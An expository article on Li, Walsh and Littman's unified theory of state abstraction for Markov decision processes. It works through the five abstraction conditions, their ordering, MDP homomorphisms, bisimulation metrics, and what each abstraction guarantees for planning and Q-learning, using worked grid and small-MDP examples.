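# Li, Walsh and Littman's theory of state abstraction in Markov decision processes

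## Markov decision processes and the grouping of states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, then chooses again. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward, use MDPs as the standard way to describe a task. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world already produce more than a million states, too many for an agent to work out separately what to do in each. State abstraction reduces the number by treating many states as one. Several versions of it already existed when Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put them into a single scheme.

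An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward of 1 that arrives $k$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^k$, so a smaller $\gamma$ gives future rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

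A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ forever:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

So the value of a state is the reward available now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands next. A Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same quantity with the first action left free: the agent takes $a$ once and follows $\pi$ from then on. The optimal Q-values, written $Q^*$, assume that every later choice is the best one available, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

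$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without looking ahead, by taking the action with the largest $Q^*$ in its current state. That largest value is the state's optimal value, $V^*(s)$. If the agent knows $R$ and $P$, it can compute $Q^*$ by planning, for example with value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values converge. If it does not know them, it has to learn from experience. Both planning and learning take more work as the number of states grows.

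### A hallway

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates state abstraction with a wide hallway. The agent stands somewhere on a grid $N$ cells wide and $M$ cells long, can move up, down, left or right, and has to reach the exit at the far end. To have some numbers to work with, make the hallway three cells wide and four long and set $\gamma = 0.9$. Stepping into row 4, the exit row, pays 1. After that the agent stays put and earns nothing more. All other moves pay 0, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Working backwards from the exit gives these optimal Q-values:

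| Row | Up | Left or right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (exit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

From row 3, going up gives a reward of 1 immediately. From row 2, the same reward is one step further away, so going up is worth 0.9, and moving sideways first multiplies the value by another 0.9. The table omits the agent's left-right position because it changes none of the entries.

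A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each ground state (a state of the original MDP) to exactly one abstract state, which represents a group of ground states. In the hallway, the obvious $\phi$ keeps the row number and drops the column, so twelve ground states become four abstract ones. In general, an $N$ by $M$ grid shrinks to $M$ abstract states. The environment produces a cell, $\phi$ maps it to a row, and the agent picks an action based only on that row. A policy for the four rows is therefore also a policy for the twelve cells, but it must treat all cells in a row the same way.

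### Building the abstract MDP

To plan with rows alone, the agent needs rewards and transition probabilities for rows, and the original MDP supplies them only for cells. The way around this is to average. First choose a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 1 for every ground state, such that the weights within each group add up to 1. Then average the rewards in each group $\bar{s}$, and do the same for the transitions from $\bar{s}$ to each group $\bar{s}'$:

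$$R_\phi(\bar{s},a) = \sum_{s\in\bar{s}} w(s)\,R(s,a)$$

$$P_\phi(\bar{s}'\mid\bar{s},a) = \sum_{s\in\bar{s}} w(s) \sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'} P(s'\mid s,a)$$

In the transition formula, the inner sum adds up the probabilities of moving from one ground state to each state in the target group, and the outer sum averages this total over the ground states in the starting group. The actions and the discount factor stay the same. The result is the abstract MDP, which the agent can solve with value iteration or any other standard method.

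In each of the three cells in row 2, the action "up" gives a reward of 0 and leads to row 3 with certainty. The abstract reward is therefore an average of three zeros, and the abstract probability of moving to row 3 is an average of three ones. The weights don't affect either result, as is always the case when the values being averaged are equal.

When the members disagree, the weights matter, and the definition leaves them almost completely open. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires only that they form a probability distribution within each group. Equal weights are the simplest choice. Another, from *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022), is to weight each state by how often a given policy visits it compared with the rest of its group:

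$$w_\pi(s) = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}} d_\pi(s')}$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often policy $\pi$ visits $s$, and $\bar{s}$ is the group that contains $s$. The averages then reflect the mix of states that an agent following $\pi$ would meet.

### Wrong models that still work

Now suppose that $\phi$ is coarser and groups rows 2 and 3 into one abstract state of six equally weighted cells. Going up from row 3 gives a reward of 1 and reaches the exit, while going up from row 2 gives 0 and leaves the agent inside the group. After averaging, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and reaches the exit half the time, which is not how it works in any cell of the real hallway. An agent in row 2 of the real hallway needs exactly two moves to reach the exit, but in the abstract MDP it might need one move or many.

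A second problem with this model is that the abstract state leaves out information from the agent's recent past. An agent that has just moved up from row 2 to row 3, for example, is certain to reach the exit with its next move up. The real sequence of abstract states is therefore not Markov, even though the abstract MDP is Markov by construction. Allen, Parikh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that abstract representations in general are not guaranteed to keep the Markov property.

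Going up is still the best action in the abstract model, and an agent that follows the abstract policy walks straight to the exit. The value $v$ of the merged state satisfies $v = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times v$, so it is about 0.91, between the true values of 0.9 for row 2 and 1 for row 3. A sideways step is worth about 0.82 and a step down about 0.78.

Abel makes the point with a milder case, in which $\phi$ merges the cells of a single row and leaves all the others separate. Going up from the merged row now leads to particular cells of the next row, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Under equal weights, an agent walking along the left wall has a one in three chance of coming out at the right wall. No single choice of weights is right for every agent, since one on the left needs all the weight on the left-hand cell and one on the right needs it all on the right-hand cell. But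 every cell in the next row is equally far from the exit, so the error doesn't change how far the agent still has to go. Abel compares such models to the statistician George Box's adage about models being wrong but useful.

Whether the abstract MDP is useful can depend on the weights, though. In the six-cell group, the definition allows all the weight to be on row 2. Going up from row 2 never leaves the group, so the exit becomes unreachable in the abstract MDP. Every action is then worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer up to down. Any positive weight on row 3 restores the right policy. This problem is easy to spot in a hallway but would be hard to spot in an MDP with a million states, so it would help to know in advance which states can be grouped without the outcome depending on the weights.

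### Four tests for merging states

Researchers had offered several answers before 2006, and they had mostly been asking slightly different questions.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that the planner already has the full MDP and wants a smaller, equivalent one. Two states can share a group only if, for every action, they have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. The algorithm starts by grouping states with equal rewards, then splits any group whose members fail the transition test, and stops when no group fails. In the hallway, it would start with row 3 in one group, because that is the only row where going up gives a reward, and all other states in a second group. Row 2 splits off next because "up" leads from row 2 to row 3. Row 1 then separates from the exit row because "up" leads from row 1 to row 2. The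 algorithm never splits a row, so it ends with the same four groups as before. Dean and Givan proved that an exact solution of the reduced MDP yields an exact solution of the original.

*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) describes the G algorithm, which needs no model to start from. The algorithm repeatedly splits the state space, using statistical measures of differences in the rewards the agent receives. It reliably found the optimal policy in one of the paper's test domains, but none of a set of runs with backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, did so.

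McCallum's *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* addresses a harder case, in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to fill the gaps from memory. The agent splits one of its internal states only when the split will help it predict utility, meaning future reward. It therefore builds only as much memory as the task needs, which may be much less than it would take to model everything it can perceive.

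Jong and Stone (2005) proposed the most permissive test in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. They called a variable policy irrelevant if some optimal policy does not depend on it, meaning that for any setting of the other variables, a single action is optimal whatever the variable's value. The condition can hold in only part of the state space. In their main example, a simulated taxi with 500 states, the passenger's destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the cab. They found such variables by solving a task and testing the resulting Q-values, then applied the abstraction to similar tasks.

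These tests can disagree, even about the hallway. Going up is an optimal action in all twelve cells (in the exit row every action is equally good). By Jong and Stone's test, the row is therefore as irrelevant as the column, and all twelve cells form one abstract state with the instruction "go up". Dean and Givan's test produces four abstract states. One state is a greater saving, but an agent that sees only one state might not be able to discover the instruction. Jong and Stone cited McCallum's warning that the distinctions needed to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it, and they built safeguards into their method.

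Nobody had a way to compare such results. Dean and Givan compared rewards and transition probabilities in a known model. Chapman and Kaelbling applied statistics to experience, McCallum split the states of an agent's memory, and Jong and Stone looked at which actions were optimal in tasks already solved. A proof that one method was safe did not carry over to another, and it was hard to say from the papers alone whether one method's groups would pass another's test, or which method would compress a given problem more.

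At the International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (ISAIM), held in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, from 4 to 6 January 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman examined what existing abstraction techniques preserve when they merge two states. A follow-up paper by Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, classifies earlier work on this basis. It lists bisimulation, the idea behind model minimization, as preserving the one-step model of rewards and transitions. The G algorithm preserves the optimal Q-values, utile distinction preserves the optimal action and its value, and policy irrelevance preserves only the optimal action.

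Behind this sorting is a common form, which Abel writes as a condition $p$ on pairs of states:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \implies p(s_1,s_2)$$

The abstraction may merge two states only if the condition holds for them. It does not have to merge every pair that qualifies, so two abstractions can satisfy the same condition even if one merges far more states than the other. The condition does not depend on how a method finds its groups or describes states. Walsh and colleagues point out that the results therefore apply to tasks written in any language, including logical formulas. Li and colleagues identified five such conditions, ranked them from finest to coarsest, and determined which are safe for planning and which for learning.

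## The five abstractions, their order, and MDP homomorphisms

The five abstractions range from the strictest, which merges states only if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving to each abstract state, to the loosest, which requires only that they share an optimal action. Each condition below applies to any two ground states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$, and the formulas follow Abel.

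### What each condition keeps

Model-irrelevance, $\phi_{\text{model}}$, is Dean and Givan's test. For every action $a$ and every group $\bar{s}'$:

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'}P(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

An agent that knows its current group but not its exact state can therefore work out its expected rewards and the probabilities of its future groups for any sequence of actions. The condition itself refers to the groups, so whether two states can merge depends on which other states have merged. Two states are bisimilar if at least one model-irrelevance abstraction merges them.

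$Q^\pi$-irrelevance, $\phi_{Q^\pi}$, compares long-run totals instead of single steps. For every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s_1,a)=Q^\pi(s_2,a)$$

This keeps what each way of behaving is worth, but not how the reward is spread over time.

$Q^*$-irrelevance, $\phi_{Q^*}$, assumes that the agent acts optimally after its first action. For every $a$:

$$Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$$

The abstraction still preserves the value of each suboptimal action, but no longer the return of an agent that keeps choosing such actions. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), a paper on robot learning, restates this definition for an arbitrary but fixed weighting of the ground states. The weights affect the abstract MDP but not which states may merge.

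$a^*$-irrelevance, $\phi_{a^*}$, keeps the best actions and their value, and discards how much worse the other actions are:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s_1,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad V^*(s_1)=V^*(s_2)$$

$\pi^*$-irrelevance, $\phi_{\pi^*}$, discards the value too. Only the choice of action has to match:

$$\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2)$$

Ties make the last two conditions ambiguous. Jong and Stone's test requires only that some action be optimal in all the merged states, which is how all twelve cells of the hallway ended up in one group. That rule can give inconsistent results when applied pair by pair. A state where only $a$ is optimal could merge with a state where $a$ and $b$ tie, and the tied state could merge with one where only $b$ is optimal, but the first and last states share no optimal action. Comparing the whole set of optimal actions, as Abel's formula for $\phi_{a^*}$ does,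 avoids the problem and gives each condition a single coarsest abstraction. With this comparison, $\phi_{\pi^*}$ divides the hallway into two groups, since all four actions tie in the exit row and only "up" is optimal elsewhere.

### Eight states that separate the levels

The hallway is too regular to show the differences between the other levels, because its four rows are the coarsest grouping under $\phi_{\text{model}}$, $\phi_{Q^*}$ and $\phi_{a^*}$. A less regular MDP separates these levels. It has two actions, $a$ and $b$, a discount factor of 0.5 and no randomness. It has eight numbered states and an end state, where the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

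| State | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | $Q^*(s,a)$ | $Q^*(s,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 1, ends | pays 1, ends | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | pays 0, leads to 3 | pays 0, leads to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | pays 2, ends | pays 2, ends | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | pays 0, leads to 5 | pays 0, ends | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | pays 2, ends | pays 0, ends | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | pays 1, ends | pays 0, ends | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | pays 1, ends | pays 0.5, ends | 1 | 0.5 |
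| 8 | pays 3, ends | pays 0, ends | 3 | 0 |
| End | pays 0, stays | pays 0, stays | 0 | 0 |

Model-irrelevance merges no states here. Only state 2, state 4 and the end state have the same rewards, and they lead to different states, so the coarsest model-irrelevance abstraction has nine groups.

Under $\phi_{Q^\pi}$, states 1 and 2 merge. State 1 gives a reward of 1 immediately, while state 2 gives no reward but leads to a reward of 2 one step later, which the discount factor halves to 1. Both actions in state 3 give a reward of 2, so no policy can change the result. The merge leaves eight groups.

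$\phi_{Q^*}$ also groups states 4 and 6, which leaves seven groups. Action $a$ has an optimal value of 1 in both states, but in state 4 the agent gets the reward of 2 only if it picks $a$ again in state 5, as an optimal agent does. Under a policy that picks $b$ in state 5, action $a$ in state 4 has value 0, so $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ keeps 4 and 6 separate.

States 6 and 7 differ only in the worse action, which yields 0 in one and 0.5 in the other, so $\phi_{a^*}$ merges them. State 4 joins the same group, leaving six groups. Finally, $\phi_{\pi^*}$ merges 6 and 8, where $a$ is the best action but has values 1 and 3 respectively. Under this abstraction, values no longer matter, so states 4 to 8, where $a$ is best, form one group, and states 1, 2, 3 and the end state, where either action is optimal, form the other.

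The savings can be larger when the abstraction drops whole variables. Walsh and colleagues describe an agent that moves on a grid with coordinates X and Y and can also raise a counter or a colour number, each with $d$ possible values. Raising the counter always costs 1, while raising the colour costs one more than its current value. Their $Q^*$-based abstraction drops the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour determines the cost of raising it. The $a^*$ version drops the colour as well, and the $\pi^*$ version keeps only X. The number of states is proportional to $d^2$ without abstraction and to $d$ with $\phi_{Q^*}$, and it doesn't depend on $d$ with the two coarser abstractions.

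### The ordering theorem

Li and colleagues arranged the conditions in a single chain, with the ground MDP, in which nothing merges, at the finest end. In Abel's notation their theorem is:

$$\Phi_0 \succeq \Phi_{\text{model}} \succeq \Phi_{Q^\pi} \succeq \Phi_{Q^*} \succeq \Phi_{a^*} \succeq \Phi_{\pi^*}$$

Here $\Phi_{Q^*}$, for example, is the collection of all abstractions that satisfy the $Q^*$ condition, and $\succeq$ means that every abstraction in the left collection also belongs to the right one. The theorem ranks conditions rather than particular abstractions, since an abstraction need not merge every pair of states that its condition allows. Walsh and colleagues note that several earlier methods merge fewer states than they could, including some that preserve $Q^*$ or the optimal action.

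Most of the chain is easy to justify. An abstraction that merges nothing cannot violate any condition, so $\Phi_0$ comes first. If two states have equal Q-values under every policy, they have equal Q-values under an optimal one, so $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ implies $\phi_{Q^*}$. If all their optimal Q-values match, the largest value is the same in both states and the same actions reach it, so $\phi_{a^*}$ follows. Dropping the requirement of equal value then gives $\phi_{\pi^*}$. The remaining step, from $\phi_{\text{model}}$ to $\phi_{Q^\pi}$, is harder to justify. It requires that every policy earn the same from any two states that have the same rewards and lead to the same groups.

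### Where the chain needs a restriction

Bisimilar states can have different Q-values under some policies. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. Two bisimilar states move, under the same action, to two successors that are also bisimilar. A policy over ground states can choose a different action in each successor. If those actions yield different rewards, the two original states have different Q-values under that policy.

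The same thing happens in the hallway under a policy that always goes up in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column of row 3 steps into the wall forever. Going up from row 2 is then worth 0.9 in the left-hand cell and 0 in the right-hand cell. The two cells are bisimilar, so $\phi_{\text{model}}$ merges them, but $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ cannot. If the condition covers every policy, only the three exit cells can merge under $\phi_{Q^\pi}$. This leaves ten groups, against four for $\phi_{\text{model}}$, the reverse of the order in the theorem. The eight-state example does not have this problem, but only because no two of its states are bisimilar.

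Luo and colleagues report that the 2006 theorem asserts the step for any policy. Abel's version of the definition also quantifies over all policies, and Walsh, Li and Littman, also writing in 2006, describe $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ as preserving the Q-values "for all policies". Under a literal reading, this step in the chain is therefore false.

It holds for policies that treat bisimilar states alike. To see why, compute $Q^\pi$ in stages, starting from $Q_0=0$ and adding one step at a time:

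$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{\bar{s}'}\sum_{s'\in\bar{s}'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_n(s',\pi(s'))$$

Suppose $Q_n$ is equal for all members of each group. If $\pi$ also assigns the same action to every state in a group, the last factor is the same for every $s'$ in $\bar{s}'$ and can be factored out of the inner sum. The sum is then the probability of entering the group, which is equal for $s_1$ and $s_2$ by model-irrelevance. Their values are therefore also equal at stage $n+1$ and, by induction, in the limit.

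Replacing the policy's action with the best action in this argument shows that bisimilar states always have the same $Q^*$. So $\phi_{\text{model}}$ implies the three coarser conditions whether or not it implies $\phi_{Q^\pi}$. Breaking ties the same way within each group of bisimilar states also gives an optimal policy that treats them alike. If the definition of $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ covers only policies that treat bisimilar states alike, the whole chain holds again.

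An agent that observes only abstract states satisfies the restriction automatically, because it has to treat merged states alike. The restriction matters when the policy can depend on information that the abstraction discards. Luo and colleagues study simulated control tasks with distracting backgrounds, where two images can show the same task state against different scenery. A policy whose actions depend on the scenery violates the restriction. Even an optimal policy can do so, if two actions are equally good and the scenery determines which one it takes. Its Q-values are still $Q^*$, but the immediate rewards it collects may differ between the two images, which can cause errors in methods that judge similarity by how the current policy behaves.

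The restriction is easy to miss. In *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) merge state-action pairs that have the same distribution of returns (discounted sums of reward) under one given policy. They state that, for any policy, the number of groups needed is at most the number of bisimulation groups times the number of actions. A chain of three states is a counterexample. Each state leads to the next and the last leads to itself, whichever action is taken. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1, and $b$ always gives 0. All three states are bisimilar, so the bound is two groups. But with a discount factor of 0.5 and a policy that picks $a$ only in the last state, the returns are 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the state and the first action, so four groups are needed.

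### MDP homomorphisms

All five conditions compare each action with the action of the same name in the other state, which rules out some obvious merges. Suppose we add to the example a state 6′ that is identical to state 6 except that the actions are swapped, so $a$ gives reward 0 and $b$ gives reward 1. Even $\phi_{\pi^*}$, the most permissive of the five, does not merge the two states, because the optimal action is $a$ in state 6 and $b$ in state 6′.

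Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed a framework that can merge them. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built it on the theory of finite-state automata, in which a homomorphism is a map from one machine to another that preserves how the machine works. An MDP homomorphism from $M$ to $M'$ consists of a map $f$ from the states of $M$ onto the states of $M'$ and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from the actions of $M$ onto the actions of $M'$. For every $s$, $a$ and every state $\bar{s}'$ of $M'$, they must satisfy:

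$$R(s,a)=R'(f(s),g_s(a)) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s':\,f(s')=\bar{s}'}P(s'\mid s,a)=P'(\bar{s}'\mid f(s),g_s(a))$$

If every $g_s$ leaves the actions unchanged, then $f$ is an ordinary state abstraction and the two equations reduce to model-irrelevance. A homomorphism is more general because $g_s$ can relabel the actions differently in each state $s$. For states 6 and 6′, $f$ maps both to the same abstract state, $g_6$ leaves the actions unchanged and $g_{6'}$ swaps them. An agent can then plan in the smaller MDP and translate the result back. If the plan assigns $a$ to the merged state, the agent takes $a$ in state 6 and $b$ in state 6′.

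Homomorphisms therefore have no place on the chain beyond model-irrelevance. They can merge 6 and 6′, which $\phi_{\pi^*}$ cannot merge, but they separate 6 and 8, which $\phi_{\pi^*}$ merges. Liu and colleagues describe them as extending bisimulation from state to state-action abstraction. Li and colleagues' scheme covers only functions of the state, and Walsh and colleagues' summary of it does not mention homomorphisms. The two lines of work were nevertheless close. In *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto (2006) combined the search for homomorphisms with methods that, like McCallum's, learn compact models of the value function.

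In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) cite Li and colleagues as a survey of state abstraction and connect two of the approaches, bisimulation and homomorphisms. They borrow lax bisimulation from process algebra, the mathematical study of interacting systems. Ordinary bisimulation compares action $a$ in one state with action $a$ in the other. The lax version requires only that for every action in one state there is *some* action in the other with the same reward and the same probability of entering each group, and vice versa. They show that two states are laxly bisimilar exactly when some MDP homomorphism maps them to the same state.

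Their example is a cross-shaped corridor with a reward at the centre and four arms, each six cells long. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. No two of the 25 cells are bisimilar, even though going south from the tip of the northern arm is equivalent to going north from the tip of the southern arm. If the actions can be relabelled, the four arms collapse into one, leaving seven groups: the centre and one for each distance from it.

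### From exact matches to distances

Even a small difference can break exact equivalence. If the reward for $b$ in state 6′ were 0.9 instead of 1, no homomorphism could merge it with state 6, although an agent that treated the two states as the same would lose very little reward. An agent that estimates rewards and probabilities from experience will find small differences like this nearly everywhere.

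One way out is to measure how far two states are from being bisimilar, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, posted online in 2012), had done. Their distance satisfies:

$$d(s,u)=\max_a\Big(c_R\,|R(s,a)-R(u,a)|+c_P\,K_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid u,a)\big)\Big)$$

The constants $c_R$ and $c_P$ weight rewards against transitions and add up to at most 1. $K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance. To turn one probability distribution into another, probability has to be moved between states, and $K_d$ is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it moves. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states then have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

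Taylor and colleagues changed how the actions are paired. Their metric matches each action in one state with the closest action in the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and takes the worst match found. A distance of zero now means lax bisimilarity. Writing $d_{\text{lax}}$ for their metric and $d_{\text{bis}}$ for the original, and assuming $\gamma \le c_P$, they proved that:

$$c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(u)| \le d_{\text{lax}}(s,u) \le d_{\text{bis}}(s,u)$$

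For state 6 and the imperfect mirror, we set both constants to 0.5 and divide all rewards by 3, since the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends immediately from both states, so the distance depends only on rewards. The original metric compares $a$ in one state with $a$ in the other and gives a distance of 1/6. The lax metric pairs the reward of 1 with the reward of 0.9 and gives 1/60, which equals $c_R$ times the difference in optimal value.

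A simple way to abstract states with such distances is to pick a state at random, group it with every state within some distance $\varepsilon$, and repeat. For the same $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed limit on the error in value is twice as large for the lax metric as for the original, $4\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$ instead of $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$, so Taylor and colleagues halved $\varepsilon$ for the lax metric when they compared the two on the cross. The lax metric still compressed the state space much faster, and the number of groups levelled off at six or seven, close to the natural seven. The original metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though neighbours can behave quite differently. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their metric may take a lot of computation.

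Later methods train neural networks to approximate distances of this kind from images or sensor readings. Luo and colleagues tested five such methods on 34 simulated control tasks with various kinds of noise. Training the network's observation encoder on the distance objective alone helped only marginally in filtering out the noise. SimSR did best on the tasks with sensor readings and Gaussian noise, but they traced most of its success to two other components, one that rescales the network's internal features and one that trains the network to predict its own next abstract state, which is the transition half of model-irrelevance.

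## What each abstraction guarantees for planning and learning

Merging states is only useful if an agent can solve the smaller problem and then act on the solution in the original one. Li and colleagues considered two ways of solving it, planning with the abstract MDP and learning from experience while observing only abstract states. For planning, an optimal policy of the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP under $\phi_{\text{model}}$, $\phi_{Q^\pi}$, $\phi_{Q^*}$ and $\phi_{a^*}$, but not always under $\phi_{\pi^*}$. For learning, $\phi_{a^*}$ also causes some problems. Walsh and colleagues restate both results.

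### Why planning can work with a wrong model

In the eight-state example, action $a$ in state 4 gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 5, where the agent can collect a reward of 2. In state 6, $a$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Merging states 4 and 6 with equal weights gives an abstract MDP in which $a$ has a reward of 0.5 and leads to state 5 with probability 0.5. Neither original state gives a reward of 0.5 for $a$, but the action's value is still correct. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is the true $Q^*$ in both states.

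The errors cancel because the abstract MDP averages rewards and transitions with the same weights. Suppose all members of each group $\bar{s}'$ have the same optimal value, $V^*(\bar{s}')$. Then:

$$R_\phi(\bar{s},a)+\gamma\sum_{\bar{s}'}P_\phi(\bar{s}'\mid\bar{s},a)\,V^*(\bar{s}')=\sum_{s\in\bar{s}}w(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

Under $\phi_{Q^*}$, every $Q^*(s,a)$ on the right is the same number, so their average is that number whatever the weights. The true Q-values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation of the abstract MDP. That equation has only one solution, so planning in the abstract MDP finds the true Q-values.

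Under $\phi_{a^*}$, the average on the right may not match any real state. Action $b$ is worth 0 in state 6 and 0.5 in state 7, so its value in the merged state is 0.25 with equal weights. Action $a$ is worth 1 in both states, so its value in the merged state is also 1. An average of numbers below 1 is also below 1, so the planner still chooses $a$, and the weights affect only the gap between the two values. The three finer conditions all imply $\phi_{a^*}$, so the same argument applies to them.

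The argument breaks down under $\phi_{\pi^*}$, because members of a group can have different optimal values. Add a state 9 to the example, where $a$ pays 0 and leads to state 8, and $b$ pays 0.5 and leads to state 6. State 8 is worth 3 and state 6 is worth 1, with $a$ the best action in both, so $\phi_{\pi^*}$ may merge them. With equal weights the merged state is worth 2. If state 9 stays separate, planning reverses the values of its two actions:

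| Action in state 9 | True value | Value in the abstract MDP |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ (pays 0, leads to 8) | 1.5 | 1 |
| $b$ (pays 0.5, leads to 6) | 1 | 1.5 |

The planner picks $b$ and loses a third of the available value. Changing the weighting of states 6 and 8 doesn't help, because both actions now lead to the same abstract state, so $b$ always looks better by its immediate reward of 0.5.

A coarser abstraction can do better here. State 9 also has $a$ as its best action, so $\phi_{\pi^*}$ may group it with 6 and 8, and with equal weights on all three states the planner correctly chooses $a$. This is luck, because the planner chooses $b$ again if all the weight is on state 9. If the two actions in state 9 swap names, $b$ becomes its best action, so even the coarsest $\phi_{\pi^*}$ abstraction must separate it from 6 and 8, and planning fails as before.

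### Expressing a policy and finding it

The abstraction can still represent the optimal policy. The rule "take $a$ in state 9 and $a$ in the merged state" is defined over abstract states and earns the full 1.5 from state 9. The planner misses this rule because it evaluates policies in the abstract MDP, where the values are wrong. Policy search can avoid this error because it tries out whole policies and compares the rewards they earn. The four possible rules for these two abstract states earn 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 from state 9 in the real MDP, so a direct comparison finds the right one. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still be effective with $\phi_{\pi^*}$.

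This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in Abel's thesis. One of its tables lists the value loss of $\phi_{\pi^*}$ as zero, while the thesis also repeats the 2006 theorem, which denies that $\phi_{\pi^*}$ always preserves the optimal policy. Abel measures value loss by the best policy that the abstraction can express:

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_s\big(V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\big)$$

$\phi_{\pi^*}$ loses nothing by this measure, but the theorem concerns the policy that planning returns. Abel states that being able to express a good policy is necessary for learning it but not sufficient. In one place, though, the thesis conflates the two, describing the optimal policy of the abstract MDP under $\phi_{\pi^*}$ as guaranteed to be optimal in the ground MDP. State 9 is a counterexample.

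### Q-learning on abstract states

Q-learning needs no model. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receiving reward $r_t$ and arriving in $s_{t+1}$, the agent moves its estimate of $Q(\phi(s_t),a_t)$ part of the way towards a target:

$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a')$$

Walsh and colleagues report that this converges to an optimal policy under $\phi_{\text{model}}$, $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ and $\phi_{Q^*}$. States 4 and 6 show why. Once the agent has learned that state 5 is worth 2, the target for $a$ is $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ from state 4 and 1 from state 6. The two states share one estimate, and updates from either state move it towards 1, however often the agent visits each.

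The abstraction $\phi_{a^*}$ merges states 6 and 7, but the target for action $b$ is 0 from state 6 and 0.5 from state 7. If the agent makes three quarters of its attempts at $b$ in state 7, the shared estimate for $b$ settles near 0.375. The estimate converges if the behaviour policy, the rule for choosing actions during learning, stays fixed. But an agent usually changes its behaviour as it learns, which can change how often it reaches each state, so the estimate may keep drifting. In either case, the estimate for $b$ ends up between 0 and 0.5 and the estimate for $a$ approaches 1, so the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate, is optimal.

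With $\phi_{\pi^*}$, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy, as state 9 again shows. Suppose the agent has come to prefer $b$ there, and so nearly always enters the merged state through state 6. It learns that the merged state is worth about 1, which makes $b$ worth 1 and $a$ worth 0.5. The estimate for $b$ is correct, so the agent's usual experience doesn't reveal a mistake. Exploring doesn't help much either, because an occasional trip to state 8 raises the value of the merged state, and with it the estimates for $a$ and $b$ equally.

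### Paying for the abstraction once

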